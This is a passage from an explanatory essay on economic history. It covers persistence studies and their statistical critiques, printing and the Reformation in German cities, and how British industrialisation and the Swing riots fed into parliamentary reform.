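Nagar and Eaves simplify when they write that western lords did not try to cap pay. England's Statute of Labourers of 1351 ordered workers to accept the wages they had earned before the plague, and it failed largely because employers competed for scarce workers. The regions therefore differed more in what lords could enforce than in what they wanted. Their account also has a problem with timing, because eastern serfdom tightened mainly from the late fifteenth century, more than a hundred years after the plague. Some historians give more weight to the profits from exporting grain to the west.

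Critics of the critical-juncture approach object that scholars identify junctures only afterwards. Plague returned to Europe many times after 1351, but the later outbreaks rarely appear on lists of junctures because no comparable divergence followed them. If a shock counts as a juncture only when institutions change, then junctures change institutions by definition. Researchers can avoid this circularity by defining shocks by their size, for example by the share of people who died, and including the large shocks that changed nothing. They would also have to specify in advance which differences between societies should matter. Nagar and Eaves make a forecast of this kind about AI. They expect institutions to diverge more the faster AI capabilities grow and the more those capabilities are concentrated in a few countries.

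### Telling the theories apart

All of these theories allow a ruling group to survive an economic transformation, so survival alone is not evidence for any one of them. They differ in their other predictions.

| Theory | What we should observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Buying back power | Elites spend more on influence or force after losing formal power, and economic policy changes little | Policy stays the same although elite spending does not rise |
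| Political replacement | Moderately secure rulers block profitable technologies that would help their rivals | Rulers block only what costs them money, however secure they are |
| Fear of the next reform | Groups accept a reform once they have a guarantee against further changes | Guarantees make no difference |
| Increasing returns | Institutions become harder to replace with age, even when no elite defends them | Old institutions fall as easily as new ones of similar initial strength |
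| Critical junctures | Equally large shocks have different results, depending on differences recorded beforehand | Earlier differences do not predict the results |

Rulers who fear replacement block a technology before it spreads, when there may be little visible unrest, while an elite that buys back power does so after other groups have gained some. A study of only countries that had already industrialised would therefore miss most of the blocking.

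An elite that buys back power is harder to distinguish from an institution that lasts through increasing returns, because economic policy stays the same in both cases. The best evidence would be records of what the elite spent before and after the rules changed. Lobbying often leaves such records, but bribery and intimidation usually do not. A study that relied on official accounts could therefore easily conclude that nobody had been defending an institution when a few people had been paying heavily to keep it.

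## How strongly do old institutions show in modern data?

Since about 2000, economists have tried to measure how much the institutions of past centuries still affect people's lives. In this work, usually known as persistence studies, they compare many places and test whether a feature the places had long ago predicts something about them now. The most famous studies report strong links. But neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, and when researchers allow for this, most of the links become hard to distinguish from chance. Few of the studies follow an institution through the intervening centuries, when the large technological changes happened.

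### Three well-known studies

*The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson's study of settler mortality, covers 64 former colonies. It measures modern institutions with a 0-to-10 index of how safe private investment was from government seizure between 1985 and 1995. In the original estimate, one extra point raised the logarithm of income per person by 0.94. Chile scored about 2.2 points higher than Nigeria, so institutions alone would make Chile about eight times as rich. It was actually about twelve times as rich.

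In a 2012 comment, the economist David Albouy objected that 36 of the 64 countries had no mortality figure of their own. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson had given them figures from other countries that they thought had similar diseases. They had also combined death rates for labourers, bishops and soldiers, including soldiers on campaign, who were more likely to die than those in barracks. When Albouy adjusted for these problems, the link between mortality and modern institutions weakened so much that the effect of institutions on income could have been almost any size.

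Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied that Albouy had discarded almost 60 per cent of their sample, including all of Latin America, and had classified campaigns inconsistently. They also showed that their results became stronger when they limited the influence of extreme death rates. This answers the worry that a few very high rates produced the result, but it does less to address the problem of borrowed rates, because two countries that share one death rate are not independent evidence.

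The estimated effect of institutions can also be too large. Suppose high mortality once made a colony's institutions two points worse, and only one point of that gap remains. Some of the country's poverty may come from the part of the gap that has closed. If researchers attribute all of that poverty to the remaining point, they will overestimate the effect of each point. The less an institution persists, the larger this error becomes. A correction proposed by Gregory Casey and Marc Klemp reduces the settler study's main estimate by 45 per cent, according to *Persistence – Myth and Mystery* (Voth, 2020).

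Under the *mita*, which Melissa Dell studied in a 2010 paper, communities inside the boundary had to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver and mercury mines. Besides the 25 per cent gap in household consumption, Dell found that stunted growth was about 6 percentage points more common among children inside the old boundary. She also used colonial and republican records to trace how the effect might have lasted. *Mita* districts had fewer large landowners and less schooling, and they still have poorer road connections. Dell attributes the difference in roads to lobbying by large landowners outside the boundary.

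The third study, *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012) by Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, concerns attitudes more than institutions. During the Black Death, people in many German towns blamed Jews for the plague and murdered them. The study compares towns that had pogroms in 1348–50 with towns that had Jewish communities but no recorded pogrom. In the 1920s, attacks on Jews were about six times as likely in the towns with medieval pogroms, and the Nazi share of the vote in 1928 was about 1.5 times as high. Their residents also sent more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The link was weaker in trading cities and in towns with heavy immigration in the nineteenth century, as we would expect if families and neighbours had passed the prejudice on.

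### Why nearby places can mislead

Researchers usually judge such links by a t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. If there were no effect, a t-statistic above 2 or below −2 would occur only about 5 per cent of the time, so researchers call such a result significant at the 5 per cent level. Persistence studies often report t-statistics of 4 or 5, which seem far too large to be due to chance.

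Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, showed how chance can produce strong correlations between historical and modern data. They simulated 250 towns scattered across a square and gave each a "historical" value and a "modern" value. Nearby towns had similar values, but the two sets of values were unrelated. When the standard errors ignored the similarity between nearby towns, the t-statistic exceeded 2 in absolute value in 38 per cent of simulations, 3 in 21 per cent, and 4 in 8 per cent. In these simulations, a true 5 per cent test would require a t-statistic of 4.4.

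The reason is spatial autocorrelation, which means that nearby places tend to resemble each other. In this simulation, the variance of the average across 250 towns is about 20 times what it would be if the towns were unrelated, so they estimate an average about as precisely as twelve independent towns would.

Broad geographical trends cause a similar error. Many things in Italy change from north to south, so two Italian variables can be closely correlated without either affecting the other. Conley and Kelly re-examined 30 persistence studies from leading journals. About a third of the studies lost significance at the 5 per cent level when Conley and Kelly added simple controls for location, before correcting any standard errors.

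### The placebo test

Conley and Kelly also tested whether imaginary history could predict modern outcomes as well as real history. In this placebo test, the "treatment" is the historical feature whose effect a study claims to measure, such as settler mortality. The test has five steps:

1. Remove the broad geographical trend from the treatment.
2. Estimate how quickly the remaining similarity between places declines with distance. Conley and Kelly assume that the spatial part of the correlation between two places a distance *h* apart is e^(−*h*/*θ*), and they estimate *θ* from the data. They also estimate how much of the variation is purely local.
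3. Generate a random treatment with the same spatial pattern. It can have no real connection with the modern outcome.
4. Run the study's regression with the random treatment in place of the real one, and record the t-statistic.
5. Repeat this many times, and count how often the random treatment gives a t-statistic at least as large as the real one did.

The share of random treatments that produce a result at least as strong as the real one is a p-value, the probability of a result that strong if the treatment had no effect. One of the 30 studies links countries' technology in 1000 BC to their incomes today. Its original p-value was 0.002, but the test with random treatments gives about 0.12.

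The simulations also test whether a study's standard errors are reliable. If the standard errors are reliable, about 5 per cent of the random treatments should appear significant at the 5 per cent level. Conley and Kelly could run this test on 24 of the studies, and in 21 of them more than 10 per cent of the random treatments appeared significant.

*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (*Journal of International Economics*, 2025) then reran the regressions from 30 studies with two corrections. It added a flexible map of how the outcome varies from place to place, so that only differences from this map counted as evidence. It also grouped the places into a few large regions, usually four, and calculated the uncertainty as if only whole regions were independent. Two of the 30 studies were then significant at the 5 per cent level, and two more at the 10 per cent level.

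The corrected p-values for the three studies above are:

| Link | Sample | Original p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settler mortality and security of property | 64 countries | below 0.001 | 0.34 |
| *Mita* and household consumption | 1,477 households | 0.001 | 0.19 |
| Medieval pogroms and the 1928 Nazi vote | 320 towns | 0.012 | 0.07 |

The settler result seems to depend mainly on differences between large regions of the world. The original regression passes the placebo test easily, with a p-value of 0.003. When Conley and Kelly compared countries only with others in the same region and controlled for distance from the equator, the ordinary p-value rose to 0.25. This comparison is unfair if sub-Saharan Africa has weaker property rights because so many settlers died there, since the regional controls then remove part of the effect being tested. If property rights are weaker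 there for some other reason, the original regression was misleading.

In Dell's own article on the *mita*, the estimated gap in consumption stayed about as large but was no longer statistically significant when she controlled flexibly for latitude and longitude. With these data, the effect of the old boundary is hard to separate from other differences across the same small area.

### What the corrected results mean

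If none of the 30 studies had found a real effect, we would still expect one or two to pass at the 5 per cent level and about three at the 10 per cent level. The actual numbers were two and four, which on their own are about what chance would produce.

But the test is also strict. With four regions, a result needs a t-statistic of about 3.2 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If an ordinary test would detect an effect four times in five, this one would detect it only about half the time, even with the same standard error. Conley and Kelly warn that an insignificant result does not show that an effect is absent. They write that the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial, and "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

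If there were no effects, about 15 of the 30 p-values should be above 0.5, but only 5 are. We can't tell from the p-values alone whether many of the effects are real but too uncertain to confirm individually, or whether journals selected studies with unusually strong correlations, some of which arose by chance.

The estimated effects also vary from region to region. Conley and Kelly divided the data for 27 studies into three or more regions and estimated the effect in each, with fewer controls than the original studies used. In 18 of them, at least one region had an effect in the opposite direction to the overall result. Kelly's earlier paper, *Understanding Persistence*, examined 25 studies and found that basic checks for geographical trends typically more than halved the effects. This suggests that the original estimates were too large as well as too confident.

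### The defence of persistence studies

Voth, who co-wrote the pogrom study, argues that persistence is real and that critics have exaggerated the statistical problem. He was responding to a 2019 paper that Kelly wrote alone, which tested the first regression in each study. Those regressions usually have few or no controls. Later regressions often compare places within the same district, which removes much of the similarity between neighbours.

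His main example is a study by Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann, who found higher literacy in the more Protestant counties of nineteenth-century Prussia. Random spatial noise predicted literacy better than the Protestant share did 56 per cent of the time in the simplest regression, but only 1 per cent of the time in the fullest one, which includes location and 35 district controls.

This objection is weaker against the 2024 paper, because Conley and Kelly chose regressions with the full set of controls. Their corrected p-value for the Prussian study is 0.12. The estimated effect fell by only about a sixth, so most of the rise in the p-value came from greater uncertainty. If Prussia's counties provide only a handful of independent comparisons, the original study overstated its precision, even if its estimate was about right.

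Voth also objected that Kelly had tested only the 1928 vote, one of the pogrom study's five measures of antisemitism. The objection still applies to Conley and Kelly, who tested the same measure. When Voth tested attacks on synagogues in 1938, another of the five, he found that random noise did better only 2 per cent of the time.

Spatial correlation is a problem beyond historical research too. *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation* (2025) reviews the papers that five leading economics journals published in 2023. Spatial correlation could affect a main result in 63 of the 131 that used observational data. Many persistence studies make some correction for it, according to Broadstreet's preview of Cirone and Pepinsky's review article, but researchers disagree about whether the usual corrections are enough. In Conley and Kelly's simulations, common methods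 helped but still produced too many false positives when places resembled each other over long distances.

Voth has since helped to develop stricter tests. Becker, Boll and Voth (2026), in *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*, provide software that detects and corrects for an extreme form of spatial dependence, in which values drift across the map without settling around an average. They demonstrate it on data from a well-known study of social mobility in the United States, so their results do not settle the dispute over the 30 persistence studies.

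Voth himself concedes that researchers can search through many combinations of past events and modern outcomes. With 20 of each there are 400 possible regressions, and about 20 would be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. Journals also rarely publish studies that find no effect. Voth points out that witch-hunts might be expected to have affected attitudes to women, much as pogroms might have affected antisemitism, yet nobody has published evidence that witch-hunts did. He suspects that researchers looked for this link and did not find it. He recommends that researchers register their hypotheses before they analyse the data.

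Voth has more confidence in studies that measure nearly the same thing at both dates, such as antisemitism in the fourteenth and twentieth centuries. A link between two different things, such as slave exports and modern income, leaves more room for other explanations. By this standard, evidence that past constitutions affect present constitutions would be more convincing than evidence that they affect present wealth. The settler study includes some evidence of this kind, since legal and political limits on rulers in 1900 explained about 20 per cent of the variation in the security of property in the late twentieth century.

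### How large are the effects?

Jaime Sevilla's *Persistence: A critical review*, published on the website of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, re-examines seven persistence studies. Two are about the African slave trade, and the others are about the plough, the medieval Church, German pogroms, Indian trading ports and Italian city-states. Sevilla re-ran the main analyses where the data were public and adjusted for the number of outcomes each study tested.

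The plain correlations average about 0.28, meaning that places one standard deviation higher on the historical measure are about 0.28 standard deviations higher or lower on the modern one. Some of this may come from causes that affect both measures, such as geography. Five of the studies used an instrumental variable to isolate the effect of the historical event itself, and their estimates averaged 0.11.

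An effect of 0.11 is small. One standard deviation more exposure to the historical event would move a town from the 50th percentile of some modern outcome to about the 54th. If two towns differed by one standard deviation in exposure, the more exposed town would have the higher outcome about 53 times in 100. A correlation of this size explains about 1 per cent of the variation between places.

The average is less reliable than its standard error of 0.02 suggests. Sevilla gives precise estimates more weight, and two of the five studies are so much more precise than the rest that they receive about 99 per cent of the weight. Neither measures whether a political institution survived. One links the slave trade to lower trust among Africans today, but its result is not statistically significant without respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria, who make up about a quarter of the sample. The other,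 Sevilla's own extension of the Italian study, finds that cities that had governed themselves in the Middle Ages were more likely to receive a gold medal for resisting fascism in 1943–45.

Sevilla also ignored whether each effect was positive or negative and chose the results that best withstood criticism. Both choices tend to raise the average. He calls the estimate naive, and 0.11 is best treated as a rough guide to what similar studies might find. It does not measure how much history matters overall, since many small historical influences could add up to a large one. For comparison, Voth reports that countries' income per person in 1500 explains about 20 per cent of the variation in their incomes in 1998.

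In the pogrom study, Sevilla found an effect of 0.11 standard deviations on attacks in the 1920s, and it remained just significant after adjustment for six outcomes. But medieval pogroms did not predict the anti-Jewish riots of the early nineteenth century, and their link with the Nazi vote had disappeared by 1933. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that antisemitism surfaced only in certain crises, and that the Nazis' later voters had other motives. The second suggestion is plausible because the party's share rose from under 3 per cent in 1928 to about 44 per cent in March 1933. Sevilla found neither suggestion persuasive, and testing them would require evidence from other periods.

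### The missing centuries

Even a secure link between two dates does not show what happened in between. Arroyo Abad and Maurer (2021), in *History Never Really Says Goodbye*, criticise well-known persistence studies for compressing history and failing to recognise institutional change. A study that compares only 1750 with 2000 does not show how institutions responded to technological shocks such as steam power, railways, the telegraph, radio and television.

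Suppose that two regions differed by 10 points on some measure of their institutions in 1750 and by 4 points in 2000. At least three histories fit these figures:

- The gap shrank steadily, by about 0.4 per cent a year.
- It stayed at 10 until factories arrived, fell to 4 within a decade, and has not changed since.
- It closed completely by 1900, and a new gap opened later for unrelated reasons.

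A regression that uses only the two end dates gives the same result for all three histories. But the first suggests that the gap will be about 3.3 in 2050, regardless of technological change. In the second, the gap will stay at 4 until another large shock. In the third, the old institutions are no help in predicting the future.

The effects of the *mita* may also have changed over time. In earlier work, Arroyo Abad and Maurer found that its effect on population had faded by the late seventeenth century, and argued that people had resisted the system, partly by moving away. The gap in modern consumption that Dell found could still be real, because the *mita* may have affected land ownership and schooling in ways that mattered later. But an explanation of that gap would then have to include what happened after independence.

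Some effects disappear for a generation and then return. *Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina et al., 2020) compares three generations of the same Chinese families. The Communist revolution and the Cultural Revolution largely removed the old elite's advantage among their children, but their grandchildren now earn about 16 per cent more than other people. Researchers who looked only at the first and third generations would have missed the collapse, and those who stopped at the second would have thought the advantage had ended permanently. These shocks were political, but a technological one could produce the same pattern.

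A study's choice of end date can even reverse its result, as Broadstreet's *Time-varying persistence* explains. Arturas Rozenas and Yuri Zhukov studied Ukrainian communities that suffered in the famine caused by Stalin's grain seizures. The hardest-hit communities were more opposed to Moscow than others early in the Second World War and again when the Soviet Union collapsed, but less opposed between 1946 and 1958, when Moscow could credibly threaten to punish them again.

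A new technology can also make an old institution matter more. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson argue that colonies with secure property rights pulled ahead only in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when industry gave people more reason to invest. The places that were richest in 1500 could have stayed ahead until then, so a comparison of 1500 with 1650 might have shown that wealth persisted, while a comparison with 1995 shows that those places became relatively poor. If this is right, industrialisation was partly responsible for the differences that economists now attribute to colonial institutions. However, the evidence for the reversal is weak. It includes the link between urbanisation in 1500 and modern income, for which Conley and Kelly give a corrected p-value of 0.80, based on 40 countries.

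Data from intervening periods can cast doubt on a claim of persistence. Voth notes that technology in 1000 BC is a poor predictor of technology in AD 1 or 1500, which makes it odd that it should predict incomes today. If the advantage had passed down through the centuries, it should also appear in data from those earlier dates.

To find out whether an institution survived a technology, researchers need to observe it shortly before the technology arrived and several times afterwards. They also need data on similar places that adopted the technology later or not at all. For printing, they would need to know how a city was governed shortly before its first press, a generation later and a century later, and how similar cities without a press were governed over the same period.

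## Did printing break the authority of church and rulers?

Economists have data close to this ideal for German cities. They know when many of the cities got presses, became Protestant and passed new laws. Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. In 1517 Martin Luther, a friar and professor in Wittenberg, circulated a list of criticisms of the Catholic Church, and by the 1550s the Church had lost its religious monopoly in much of northern Europe. Printing probably helped break that monopoly, but estimates of how much are unreliable. Most kings, princes and city councils kept their power, and many gained from the Church's losses.

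### From cheap pamphlets to new laws

Rubin (2012) reports in *Printing and Protestants* that book prices fell by about 85 per cent after the press spread, partly because of changes in papermaking and ink. Luther's thirty publications between 1517 and 1520 sold over 300,000 copies. Reformers relied heavily on pamphlets of about eight pages, which were cheap and easy to hide. The pamphlets were written to be read aloud, so they also reached people who could not read.

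These pamphlets spread quickly. Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, traced Luther's titles across the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of German and neighbouring territories under an elected emperor. Most titles published in several cities had editions both within 400 kilometres of Wittenberg and farther away. For 83 per cent of these titles, the first near and far editions appeared in the same year.

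Clergy and educated townspeople usually read the pamphlets first and spread the ideas by preaching and conversation. Townspeople now had a choice of religion, which weakened the Church's main threat, excommunication. Citizens who had no say in city government began pressing their councils for reform. Many councils eventually gave in and passed church ordinances, laws that reorganised worship and moved schools, hospitals and poor relief from the Church to the city. In Zwickau, for example, printers issued Lutheran works in 1523, the council failed to suppress protests in 1524, and the city adopted the Reformation by law in 1529.

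This order of events is consistent with printing having caused the change. But printers also followed demand, and a city already turning against the Church was a good market for Luther's writings.

### Were cities with presses more likely to become Protestant?

The published version of *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014) reports that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. In a simple comparison across Europe as a whole, however, cities with presses were slightly less likely to become Protestant than cities without them.

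One reason is that the Church was among the printers' best early customers. It ordered service books, propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, and indulgences, the certificates that Luther attacked. Cities with a bishop were therefore more likely to attract a press. They were also more likely to stay Catholic, which could hide any effect of printing.

Rubin tried to solve this problem by using distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable. Most early printers had been Gutenberg's apprentices or business partners, and they kept the recipe for metal type secret, so cities near Mainz tended to get presses sooner. If distance from Mainz affected a city's religion only through printing, it can isolate the effect of the press. The 2012 draft gives these estimates of how much more likely a city with a press was to be Protestant:

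| Date | Ordinary comparison with controls | Using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | No significant difference | 52.1 points |
| 1560 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points |
| 1600 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points |

The headline estimate fell from 52 points in the draft to 29 in the published version because the draft's summary gives the figure for 1530 rather than 1600. Rubin attributes the decline over the century to the spread of presses to more cities, the influence of politics, and the Catholic Church's campaign to reverse its losses.

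The difference between the two columns is a bigger concern. Rubin argues that the Church's early use of print biases the ordinary comparison. But the instrumental estimates also depend on the statistical method, which treats having a press as a matter of degree, although a city either had one or did not. When Rubin used a method designed for yes-or-no causes, the estimate for 1600 became negative and was not statistically significant.

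Zhao questions the use of distance from Mainz as an instrument for access to printing. Presses had reached more than 120 cities in 12 present-day countries by 1480, so distance should hardly have limited access by 1500. Zhao also argues that distance from almost any place can appear to matter, because neighbouring cities tend to resemble each other. Other economists had used distance from Wittenberg to predict which cities became Protestant. Zhao replaced Wittenberg with 25 other places, including Rome, Vienna and an arbitrary point in the Black Forest, and 24 of them also gave statistically significant results. Taken literally, the result for Rome implies that being closer to Rome made a city more likely to become Protestant.

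That test does not directly refute Rubin, because it concerns Wittenberg, not Mainz. Zhao also simulated outcomes that depended only on distance from one place, and found that distance from an irrelevant place was statistically significant in 94 per cent of trials. But the simulations had 1,000 observations and no random variation in the outcome, which makes false positives much more likely than in real data.

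Rubin checked that distance from Mainz was unrelated to several other causes of Protestantism, such as whether a city had a bishop or governed itself under the emperor. This helps, but distance could still be related to causes he didn't check. Presses probably made cities more likely to become Protestant, but the 29-point estimate is not a reliable measure of how much.

### The press or competition between printers?

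A city's press might print nothing that offended its rulers. About 40 per cent of printing cities had only one firm. City councils, which at first opposed the Reformation, often gave their official work to a single printer, who risked losing it by publishing Luther. Competitors without a council contract had less to lose by publishing him, and they needed a bestseller more.

Many printers cared more about sales than doctrine. All five major firms in Strasbourg, including one run by a committed Catholic, published Protestant works. In Erfurt, one printer published both Luther and the papal decree condemning him.

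In *New Media and Market Structure*, a preliminary draft, Dittmar and Seabold (2017) tested whether competition between printers affected Protestant publishing in 191 German-speaking cities. They used the wording of titles to classify authors as Protestant or Catholic, and correctly classified 86 per cent of the authors whose affiliation was known. They then compared cities by how many printing firms each had between 1508 and 1517, before Luther's ideas reached the market. The table gives the increase in a city's chance of producing a given number of Protestant publications between 1518 and 1554, compared with similar cities in the same area.

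| Protestant publications | One firm rather than none | Several firms rather than one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 | 24 points | 26 points |
| At least 25 | 33 points | 25 points |
| At least 50 | 16 points | 34 points |

Both the press and competition seem to have mattered, and competition mattered more for producing Protestant works in large numbers. Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019) reports that competition may have contributed as much as the press to the changes that followed.

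Cities with lively trade or independent-minded citizens might have both attracted more printers and been more open to Luther, so Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of printers between 1508 and 1517 as an instrumental variable. A master printer's death often broke up agreements between firms and made it easier for newcomers to enter, and its timing should have had little to do with the city's religious views. They also controlled for the number of firms in each city in the previous decade.

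By this method, each additional firm led to about 134 more Protestant publications and about 56 more Catholic ones, but Dittmar and Seabold acknowledge that they cannot consistently rule out an equal effect on both sides. The evidence that competition increased printing is therefore stronger than the evidence that it favoured Protestants. Their count seems to include every firm active at any time in the decade. If so, a printer who died and his replacement could count as two competitors even though they never worked at the same time.

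Cities that printed more Protestant material were in turn more likely to pass Reformation laws. A city with Protestant output one standard deviation higher between 1518 and 1521 was 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to pass such a law by 1554. The difference is modest, and it was not statistically significant in one of the four versions of the comparison.

### Which cities changed their laws?

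Wittenberg's council passed the first church ordinance in 1522, under pressure from protesters and against the orders of the local prince. Luther was 200 kilometres away in Wartburg castle at the time. *Public Goods Institutions, Human Capital, and Growth* (Dittmar and Meisenzahl, 2019) covers 239 German cities, of which 103 adopted lasting ordinances, most of them by 1545.

The ordinances made schooling compulsory and free for the poor. They also set up municipal health care and poor relief, and required audits of public and church money. The schools' main purpose was to train officials and clergy to keep the new system running.

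A city could become Protestant without changing its laws. In Bautzen, the Catholic bishop prevented a legal change by agreeing to share the cathedral with Protestants. The agreement still governed the use of the building in 2018.

Dittmar and Meisenzahl used plague outbreaks in the early 1500s to separate the effect of the ordinances from other differences between cities. Plague struck some cities but not others nearby, and the cities it struck were more likely to adopt ordinances. Members of the governing elite often fled the plague, which discredited them. Newcomers replaced the dead and gained political rights a few years later, and people had new reason to want public health care.

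Only plague outbreaks in the early 1500s had this relationship with a city's long-run growth. If the direct effects of plague, such as higher wages, were the reason, outbreaks in other periods should have shown it too. This supports the view that the ordinances, and not the plague itself, explain the relationship.

Plague also led to more religious printing, so some of the Protestant printing in these cities resulted from political upheaval rather than starting it. This is a reason for caution about the link between printing and new laws.

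By 1800, cities with ordinances had grown significantly larger than other cities and had more highly educated people relative to their size. Dittmar and Meisenzahl measured education by counting people listed in a large dictionary of German biography. After a city adopted an ordinance, the number of such people who moved there rose by roughly a quarter to a third more than elsewhere. The gains came first in government, education and the church, and later in business. Cities that became Protestant without adopting an ordinance had no similar gain.

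The size of this effect depends partly on the measure. Before 1520, the cities that later passed ordinances averaged 1.4 people in the dictionary, compared with 0.3 in the other cities. Afterwards the averages were 23.5 and 5.5, so the gap widened, but both groups grew about seventeenfold. The timing is better evidence, because migration to the cities with ordinances jumped in the 1520s and did not change in the others.

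### Printing without a Reformation

Italy had many presses and stayed Catholic, but it barely affects Rubin's estimate because the method leaves out countries where every city had the same religion. The 29-point figure therefore applies only to places where a city could either turn Protestant or stay Catholic, mainly within the Holy Roman Empire. In Italy and Spain, printing was not enough to bring about a Reformation.

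The Ottoman Empire, by contrast, had little printing in its main languages. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing in Hebrew in Constantinople by the 1490s, but the first press there to print in Ottoman Turkish opened only in the 1720s. The economists Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin argued in a 2012 article that sultans restricted printing in Arabic script to protect the religious scholars who gave their rule legitimacy. Cheap books would have weakened those scholars' control of religious knowledge. The Ottomans quickly adopted guns, which posed no such threat.

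According to many accounts, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. Historians such as Kathryn Schwartz doubt this, because nobody has found the decrees and the story comes largely from European writers. Scribes already supplied readers with manuscripts, so demand for printed books may have been low. Ibrahim Müteferrika, who ran the first Ottoman Turkish press, published fewer than twenty titles. That fits weak demand, but the sultan's licence excluded religious works, which fits the theory about legitimacy. Either way, the Ottoman case cannot show whether the sultans' authority would have survived mass printing.

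China is a better test. Printers there were using carved wooden blocks by the ninth century, and in the tenth the government sponsored a printed edition of the Confucian classics. Printed books then helped candidates prepare for the examinations that selected imperial officials. The examinations continued through changes of dynasty, with interruptions, until 1905. In Korea, printers were using metal type by 1377, decades before Gutenberg. King Taejong set up a royal type foundry in 1403, and his dynasty ruled until 1910.

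Competition between printers cannot fully explain the difference, because commercial publishers competed in China too. A more likely explanation is that power in Germany was divided among princes, bishops and self-governing cities. When one authority condemned a writer, another could protect him, as the ruler of Saxony protected Luther. The Chinese and Korean states were more centralised and made printing part of their own administration. However, this explanation rests on a few cases that differed in many other ways.

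### What broke, and who gained?

The Church lost its religious monopoly, and Protestant rulers closed monasteries and took their wealth. Dittmar and Meisenzahl, summarising research by Davide Cantoni, Jeremiah Dittmar and Noam Yuchtman, report that Protestant princes built many more palaces and administrative buildings but did not build more schools. Graduates of Protestant universities increasingly worked for secular governments, and students turned from theology to subjects that prepared them for public office.

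Ordinary residents gained more in the cities, where they got schools and poor relief. But the ordinances did not change how cities chose their rulers. In some northern cities reform came close to a coup, but elsewhere councils that had resisted it often stayed in office and took over services the Church had run.

Princes also crushed the peasant revolts of 1524–26, and in 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let them decide the religion of their own territories, with exceptions for some cities. The main exception to this pattern of rulers keeping power was the Netherlands, where Protestantism became part of a revolt that ended Spanish rule in the north.

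The Holy Roman Empire lasted until 1806. Some of the new city institutions outlived the Protestant governments that created them. Amberg passed a church ordinance in the 1540s. After the city came under Catholic Bavaria in the early 1600s, its new rulers deliberately kept the schools.

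## Did industrialisation remove the old ruling class?

Printing mostly moved power from the Church to existing rulers. Industrial machinery threatened those rulers more directly, because it created fortunes and crowded towns outside the landed estates that supported them. Britain's landowners gave up control of Parliament in steps over about a century, and the aristocracy stayed rich until after the First World War. The ruling groups of Prussia and Japan kept power while their countries industrialised, and lost it mainly through military defeat.

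### From threshing machines to the Reform Act

Economists have traced one path from a new machine to a change in Britain's constitution. In 1786 Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine, which separates grain from chaff. Threshing by hand provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began a wave of machine-breaking, arson and looting that spread to 45 counties. People called these the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", the made-up name signed on threatening letters to farmers.

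*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to find out which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of parishes with a machine and 13.6 per cent of those without. Farmers may have avoided machines where they expected trouble, so the study used soil as an instrumental variable. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with heavier soil had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830–32, but about as much unrest as other parishes in earlier decades.

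The size of the effect is much less certain. In the ordinary regression, each recorded machine is associated with about 0.35 more riots, which would mean machines caused only about 7 per cent of the riots. The estimate based on soil is 6.6 riots per machine, which would mean machines caused more riots than took place. The first figure is probably too low, because most machines are missing from the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had advertisements that mentioned one.

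In March 1831 the House of Commons approved a bill to reform the electoral system by 302 votes to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, then asked for an election, which became in effect a referendum on the bill. His party, the Whigs, supported limited reform, while most of their Tory opponents opposed any reform. The average share of a constituency's seats held by Whigs and their Radical allies rose from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent.

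Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015). Each extra riot raised the Whig share by about 0.47 percentage points. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, so the riots would account for about 4.5 points of the Whigs' 13.7-point gain, or a third, although Aidt and Franck put it at about half. Riots more than 50 kilometres away had no clear effect, and the riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them.

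Aidt and Franck also used travel time from Sevenoaks, the village where the riots began, as an instrumental variable. This gives an estimate of 2.5 points per riot, or about 24 points for the average constituency, which implies that the Whigs would have lost ground without the riots. But like distance from Mainz in the research on printing, distance from Sevenoaks is correlated with many other differences between regions. Latitude, longitude and a few other geographical measures explain 84 per cent of its variation, so the smaller estimate is easier to believe.

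Both steps probably happened, but the machines and the riots only helped reform win a close contest. The Whigs had favoured reform long before 1830. The House of Lords rejected the bill after the election, and it became law in June 1832 only after riots in the towns and a promise from the king to create new peers if necessary. The farm labourers who had rioted did not get the vote.

### Who got the vote, and when?

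Four reforms account for most of the growth in the electorate up to 1918. The table's figures for 1832 come from the Open University's *Parliamentary reform*, those for 1867 from *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000), those for 1884 from Revision World's *Reform of the electoral system*, and those for 1918 from *The Representation of the People Act, 1918* (Peplow, 2018). The 1832 figures cover England and Wales, and the others cover the whole United Kingdom.

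| Reform | Voters before | Voters after | Main groups added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1832 | 366,000 | 650,000 | Better-off townsmen and tenant farmers |
| 1867 | 1.4 million | 2.5 million | Many working men in towns |
| 1884 | About 3 million | 5.7 million | Many working men in the countryside |
| 1918 | 7.9 million | 21.4 million | Nearly all other men, and most women over 30 |

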